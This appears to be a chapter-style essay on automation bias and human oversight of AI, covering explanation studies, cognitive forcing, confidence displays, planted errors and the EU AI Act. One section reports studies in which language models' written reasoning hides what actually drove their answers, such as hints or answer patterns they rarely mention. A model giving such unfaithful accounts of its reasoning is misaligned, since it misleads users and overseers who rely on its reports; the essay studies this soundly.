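Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that explaining why an automated aid might err can increase trust in it even when it doesn't deserve that trust. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of countryside, with help from an automated detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the experimenters had told them why it might err. Students who were given this explanation trusted the detector more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. Knowing why a detector sometimes fails makes its failures seem less alarming, but doesn't necessarily help people recognise when it is wrong.

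Some reasons persuade people without containing any information. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues reported an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. When the person had 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they heard that reason or none, and 42% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. People seem to have listened to the reason more carefully when agreeing meant a longer wait.

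In a small 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, empty explanations of a program's recommendations produced about as much trust as real ones.

If explanations mainly persuade people to accept advice, they will appear to improve decisions whenever the AI is much better than its users. In an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people who saw the AI's advice with explanations 74.6%. Anything that persuaded these people to replace ten of their own typical answers with the AI's would have given them between three and four more correct answers. We therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the explanations helped anyone judge the advice.

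Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

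On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting the answer reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

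The exception was the book reviews, where explanations made people somewhat more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to be careful.

Poor explanations do not seem to be the main problem. The researchers also tried highlights chosen by a person, and these did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews. For the logic questions, they based the explanations on a revision book, then wrote a supporting argument for each wrong option in the same style, so participants saw a competent case for whatever answer the AI chose. These arguments do not help people much unless they can tell sound ones from unsound ones, which is the skill the test was designed to measure.

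### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that earlier explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task, which left people little reason to read them. They predicted that people would use an explanation if it made checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task themselves.

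They tested this with 731 people who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The mazes came in three sizes, from a 10-by-10 grid to a 50-by-50 grid.

In the small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance. Finding the way through such a maze is tedious, but checking whether the drawn route crosses a wall is fairly easy.

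The form of the explanation mattered too. Some participants got the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace themselves. The list contained all the information in the drawing, but people who had it accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. So an unhelpful explanation does not always make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

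People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the final experiment, participants could see only the AI's suggestion and earn 100 credits, or see its route as well and earn fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. These results are consistent with people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, as in the rule for when checking is worth the effort.

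In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. They saw only three wrong suggestions each, 45 in all, so the true rate of accepting wrong exits could still be as high as about 7%. A more serious problem is that a computer able to detect the illegal step and change the colour could also reject the route without anyone looking at it. The plain drawing is therefore a better test of what explanations can do for people.

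Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes a general theory that an explanation improves a person's decisions to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, and so does a machine-checked proof. Highlighting pixels on a scan does not, because a doctor who looks at the highlighted area still has to work out whether it contains a tumour.

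Suppose a person solves about 80 mazes in 100 correctly and an AI solves about 70. Every wrong route crosses a wall, so the person can check the AI's routes, accept the 70 valid ones and solve the other 30 mazes alone. The person gets 24 of those right, for a total of 94. If solving a maze takes two minutes and checking a route takes ten seconds, the whole job takes about 77 minutes, compared with 200 without the AI.

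In the scan example, perhaps five of the AI's 30 mistakes come with an absurd highlight, such as a mark outside the lung. The doctor rereads those five scans and gets four right, but has no reason to single out the other 25. The table compares the results.

| | Maze with route drawn | Scan with pixels highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes that the explanation exposes | 30 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Right if the person redoes those and accepts the rest | 94 | 74 |
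| Right if the person ignores the AI | 80 | 80 |
| Right if the person accepts everything | 70 | 70 |

This doctor does better with the highlights than by accepting every diagnosis, but would do better still without the AI. The example favors both explanations, since it assumes that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder than average for the person. It also assumes that the AI's correct diagnoses never come with absurd highlights. In practice they might, and Fok and Weld warn that a person may then reject a right answer because its explanation is wrong.

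Even a drawn route allows only some kinds of check. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route through a wall does not prove that it has none. Some other answers cannot be verified at the time. For example, a judge who sees every factor behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend still cannot check whether it will come true.

In support of their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations in five of these let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. The other 24 include no clear case of this. In three of them, including two from Bansal and colleagues, people given explanations did better than either alone, but they also did so without explanations, when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

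Fok and Weld classified the explanations in this comparison after the results were known. A sceptic could say that "verifiable" is just their label for explanations that worked, much as critics said of "complacency" in accident reports. But the theory does make predictions that could turn out false. For a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest, Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to one exit will not help people and the AI do better together than either would alone, but that showing the shortest route to all three will. Someone could test this with the same kind of mazes.

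On this theory, an explanation does not have to describe how the AI reached its answer. A mathematician may guess a result and prove it later, and the proof can be valid without describing how she guessed. Rudin's demand for a true account of the model's reasoning is therefore stricter than necessary for checking a single answer. But someone who wants to know whether a model discriminates needs that account, and so does an applicant who wants to contest a bank's refusal.

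### The stated reasoning of language models

Current language models can explain any answer at length, and many write out a chain of reasoning before answering. The model generates this text in the same way as the rest of its output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) note from their review of earlier research that the text need not reflect what determined the answer. A reader could easily mistake it for a record, like MYCIN's list of rules, of how the model reached its answer.

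In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written explanations gave other reasons for choosing (A) and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Much newer models have replaced both, so these percentages may no longer apply.

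A simple hint can change a model's answer without the model writing out any reasoning. When the evaluation group METR used hints so complex that models had to work through them step by step, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the models had used the hints. Written reasoning may therefore be more informative about problems a model can solve only by writing out the steps than about a bias that acts in a single step.

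A user checking a single answer needs an explanation that helps show when the answer is wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) studied whether explanations do this with 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A reader can find a contradiction without knowing the subject.

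Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A long chain of reasoning can therefore raise a reader's confidence while also taking longer to check.

Displayed reasoning has had better results with experts. In the radiology experiment, a model's advice raised doctors' accuracy by about 5 percentage points on its own and by about 12 with step-by-step reasoning. Perhaps the doctors checked each step against the image. If the reasoning mentions a bright ring around a lesion, a radiologist can look for the ring. But average accuracy would also rise if the reasoning only persuaded doctors to accept more advice from a model that was usually right. To separate these possibilities, one would have to compare how often doctors accepted the model's wrong answers with and without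 the reasoning.

Citations can help readers check an answer, but only if readers look them up. Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, irrelevant pages. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. For those who did not, the presence of a citation was enough to raise trust, much as an empty excuse was enough to win compliance at the photocopier.

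The results with the dermatology system CORA suggest that a source can help people reject an answer it plainly fails to support, but that a source which seems to support a wrong answer may do more harm than having no source. Sources also vary greatly in how much effort they take to check. A reader can check a link to the exact sentence that gives a drug's maximum dose in seconds, but a link to a 60-page guideline leaves the reader to do most of the searching.

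For the shopkeeper, the most useful explanation of a £2,400 travel claim would be a list of the receipts that make it up. Anyone can check such a list against the folder without understanding tax law or the program. A fluent paragraph about the rules on travel expenses would be harder to check and might omit the fact that one receipt appears twice. But to find a receipt that the program had missed, the shopkeeper would also have to go through the folder and look for receipts that aren't on the list.

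Language models can also rely too much on another program's output. Liu and Gao had models inspect computer code for security flaws, using notes from another program, some of them false. False notes that a safety check was present made several models miss real flaws. False notes that a check was missing did much less harm, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. The reassuring notes were just as easy to verify, but the models were less likely to try. Telling them to be more careful did not reliably help. When the researchers had one model verify each note in a separate step and then showed it which notes had failed, its accuracy with false reassurances rose by 12 percentage points. With a second model, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

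## Other remedies: changing the task, the training and the rules

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's answer. A shopkeeper who estimates the tax bill before opening the program has something to compare with the figure on the screen. Doctors used such measures before they had AI advice, for example by pausing before a diagnosis or explicitly ruling out an alternative.

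### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the three forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

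When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing design. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The middle column is not in the paper but is estimated from the other two.

| | AI wrong (a quarter of meals) | AI right (three-quarters) | All meals |
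|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

Forcing raised people's accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. It also seems to have lowered their accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. On these figures, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five (5/(5 + 19) ≈ 0.21). If the AI were right 95% of the time and people responded in the same way, forcing would lower their accuracy by almost 4 points. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be partly due to chance. But any measure that makes people equally sceptical of all advice will also make them reject some correct advice. That may be worthwhile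 when accepting a wrong answer is much more harmful than rejecting a right one.

Buçinca and her colleagues also measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They conclude that forcing mostly helped people who scored high on it. That is true of the full task, which required choosing both ingredients correctly. When the AI was wrong, high scorers improved from 2% to 11%, while low scorers' rise from 3% to 6% could have been chance. But on the first choice alone, the two groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

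Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). The high scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less, though they benefited at least as much as anyone. A company that chose between designs by asking its users would probably choose one that lets more errors through.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing has made automation bias worse in some studies. Perhaps people feel they have done their checking once they have completed a compulsory step.

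Answering first can also make people cling to their answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people who had already answered and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. A person with a 50% chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so confident people resisted the AI more than their accuracy justified.

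Language models often produce a plan or a long draft instead of a single answer, so there may be no obvious first answer to ask for. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead had people answer questions about a model's plan for a piece of writing. Some of the 214 participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some got no questions. Three of the five plans contained a planted error.

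People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. They accepted significantly fewer than people who answered the "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than people who got no questions. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful.

In the paper's adjusted analysis, however, questions about assumptions roughly halved the odds of an accurate judgement compared with no questions. This analysis ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results, yet the researchers call the two consistent, so they may have coded accuracy backwards. Until somebody resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence that such questions help.

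### Showing how sure the system is

A system can also display a confidence score with each answer, so that people know which answers to check. This can help only if the scores are lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong. If a tax program reports 99% confidence in every return, the shopkeeper can't use the scores to decide which returns to check.

The user also has to do better than the system on the cases it is unsure about. Suppose a system is confident in 80 cases out of 100 and gets 95% of them right, but gets only 60% of the other 20 right, for a total of 88. A user who takes over the 20 doubtful cases and gets 75% of them right raises the total to 91. One who gets only 55% right lowers it to 87, even though the display was accurate. People and machines often find the same cases hard, as the doctors and CORA did with the dermatology questions, so the second outcome may be common.

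In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, people used an AI's predictions to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Showing the AI's confidence helped them match their trust to its accuracy on each case, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that this was because participants had too little knowledge that the AI lacked. In Buçinca's experiment, telling people when the AI was unsure made no significant difference compared with giving them an explanation alone.

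*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on a language model's answer when it includes a first-person expression of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but...". If every answer includes such a phrase, however, people will either distrust the good answers too or learn to ignore the phrase.

The best recent test of such a warning with a language model is a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The researchers gave 72 doctors six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The remedy combined a note about how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test with a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different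 families.

Doctors who saw the note and the ratings, which take seconds to read, scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores by 14 points. The remedy may therefore recover about half of the loss, although the two trials used different models.

The trial may overstate how well the traffic light would work in a clinic. The researchers deliberately put errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. Outside the trial, models trained on similar text can make the same error, and the light would then be green when it should be red. The light is also another automated output that doctors may learn to trust without checking. The doctors saw the note and the light together, so it is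 unclear which helped.

### Training with deliberate failures

Most people learn to use a decision aid while it is working correctly. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the aid make mistakes, while others were only told that it could. The researchers then measured how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

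People who had seen the aid fail checked significantly more, though still less than they should have. One of the 12 people in this group followed wrong advice, compared with four of the 12 in the other group. That difference could easily be chance, so the experiment was too small to establish whether the training reduced this error too.

Seeing a failure probably works better than a warning because it changes what people expect. The shopkeeper knows in principle that the tax program could be wrong, but has never seen it happen. One simulated return with a duplicated receipt would take ten minutes and might be more convincing than a page of warnings. The effect may fade over years of correct returns, and the shopkeeper may learn to look only for duplicated receipts.

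Training can also reduce one kind of error but not another. In their experiment comparing pairs with individuals, Skitka and her colleagues taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. These participants followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. This may be because an instruction on a screen reminds people of their training, and they get no such reminder when the aid is silent.

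General courses on AI have weaker support. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when trained to use them. But the doctors in Pakistan had taken such a course, and wrong advice still misled them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) concludes from earlier research that training can reduce but not eliminate automation bias.

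### Planting errors in real work

An organisation can keep up the effect of such training by planting errors among real cases. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The screener then sees a message explaining that the weapon they reported was a test, or identifying the one they missed.

One reason to plant errors is that people often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. As an AI improves and its errors become rarer, checking it becomes more like searching for the rare tools. If a system makes one error in 1,000 cases, planting one in every 100 makes errors about 11 times as common for the checker.

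Planted errors also let a firm estimate what share of real errors its staff catch. Suppose a firm plants 50 errors in a month, and its staff catch 40 of them and 8 real ones. If the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, the staff caught about 80% of both, so there were probably about ten real errors and two got through. Without the planted errors, the firm would know that its staff had found eight errors, but not whether those were nearly all of them or very few.

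The estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to find than real ones. Planting errors also takes staff time, and the firm has to remove any that staff miss before they reach a customer or a patient. A hospital would need a very dependable way to do this before showing a doctor a false diagnosis. Reusing cases it has already resolved would be safer.

### Accountability and second checkers

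The pilots who felt more accountable checked their automation more often, but they might have been more careful people anyway. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick addressed this problem in an experiment published in 2000 by choosing what each participant was accountable for. People held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not accountable.

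The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people are accountable for. A benefits office that judges its staff by the number of claims they process gives them a reason to accept the computer's decision quickly. Accountability for accuracy can also backfire if managers treat some mistakes more harshly than others. A doctor may have more explaining to do after overriding a correct AI than after following a wrong one, so doctors can protect themselves by agreeing with the AI.

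Adding a second checker may not help, since the pairs in Skitka's experiment did no better than people working alone. If two people each catch 80% of errors independently, together they miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because the other is also looking, and catches only 55%, together they miss about 20% (0.45²), the same share that one careful person would miss alone.

The two people also can't be independent if they rely on the same faulty source, as a second officer on the *Royal Majesty* would have done by plotting the same GPS positions again. A second checker is more useful if they form a judgement before seeing the computer's answer or the first person's. This takes nearly as much work as doing the job twice, so it makes most sense for decisions that are rare and serious.

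### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The article mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on the system, especially when it gives recommendations for people to act on. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers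 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

For systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt. The separation matters because the pairs in Skitka's experiment worked together.

Laws rarely mention automation bias, but people can know about the bias and still show it. Skitka's participants who were taught about automation bias still missed what the aid did not announce. A company could therefore give its staff an accurate leaflet about the bias without improving their decisions. Checking whether overseers catch planted errors would be a better test of compliance.

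These duties do not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

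### Can oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a computer, 14 stressed that officials should use their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green's first objection is that most evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge which outputs are wrong, and they often make the decision worse when they override an algorithm.

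His second objection is that the policies still make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than its staff, then tell critics that the staff check every decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the staff who were meant to check.

Green's example is the Detroit police's arrest of an innocent Black man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation and said the technology had not failed, yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they did not choose to buy such an inaccurate system.

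Courts can make the same mistake. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, finding that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may not change any.

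Some of Green's own evidence is more favourable to oversight. He cites an evaluation of a program that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The county's staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. They had the details of the report as well as the algorithm's score, which gave them information that the algorithm lacked.

Gaube and colleagues defend oversight on the condition that organisations design it properly, which means assigning the job to particular people, training them, and giving them enough time, information and power to intervene. Much of what is now called oversight does not meet these conditions. An official who has to approve 300 decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the official has time to check only 48 and has to approve the other 252 without a proper check.

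Gaube and colleagues also do not expect one person to catch everything. One person may check individual outputs, while a developer tracks the error rate over several weeks and someone else makes sure the organisation follows the law. A developer with a month of results could notice that a tax program makes errors on foreign income, which a clerk looking at one return would probably miss.

Both positions hold institutions responsible for making oversight work. They differ more on who must prove that it works. Green wants government agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they use it. Agencies would first test whether people can oversee the algorithm, initially with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it. A public body would then approve or reject the proposal. This would take time and money, and would sometimes delay a program that is better than the officials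 it assists. For decisions about prison or child protection, the expense and delay seem justified, since the alternative is to test the oversight on the people it is meant to protect.

Green also argues that even perfect oversight would be harmful if it made an unjust system easier to defend. But this is an objection to the system rather than to the oversight. For example, any reason for police not to use facial recognition at all would apply whether or not someone checked its matches.

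### When to remove the check

Removing a human check that adds nothing can save an organisation money and may also improve its decisions. Green accepts letting an algorithm make most or all of the decisions when it is trustworthy and the decisions need little discretion. He notes that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. In Buçinca's meal task, people with a forcing design picked the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

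Average accuracy alone does not justify removing a human check, because the few errors that people catch may be the serious ones. An organisation needs to compare the system with and without human checkers on similar cases, and weigh the errors that get through each way.

Sweden's MASAI trial made a comparison of this kind with more than 100,000 women in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer, and only the mammograms with the highest scores had a second reader. This reduced the number of readings by 44%. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group. Readers might have missed some of these cancers at the screening. The result is good evidence that most of the second readings were unnecessary with the software's help. It does not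 show that the software could work alone, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret. Suppose staff check 3,000 of a system's decisions and never prevent a serious error. By the rule for runs without errors, the chance that a check prevents one is probably below 0.1%. If a serious error costs £500, a check is worth at most about 50p, so paying £2 for it is wasteful. But if a serious error costs £50,000, a check could be worth up to £50, and the same record is not enough reason to remove it.

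The record also has two possible explanations. The system may have made no serious errors, or the staff may have stopped looking for them. Relying on the system alone is safe only in the first case. In the second, the staff add nothing, but the errors remain. Planted cases can distinguish the two, since staff who catch most of them were evidently looking.

An organisation that removes routine checks can still audit a random sample of decisions, which would show if the system got worse. It can also let people appeal to a person. Someone hearing an appeal has a specific objection to examine, whereas a routine checker may not know what to look for. But Green points out that appeals come after the harm and help only people who know about them and have the means to pursue them. The audit should therefore include decisions that nobody appealed.
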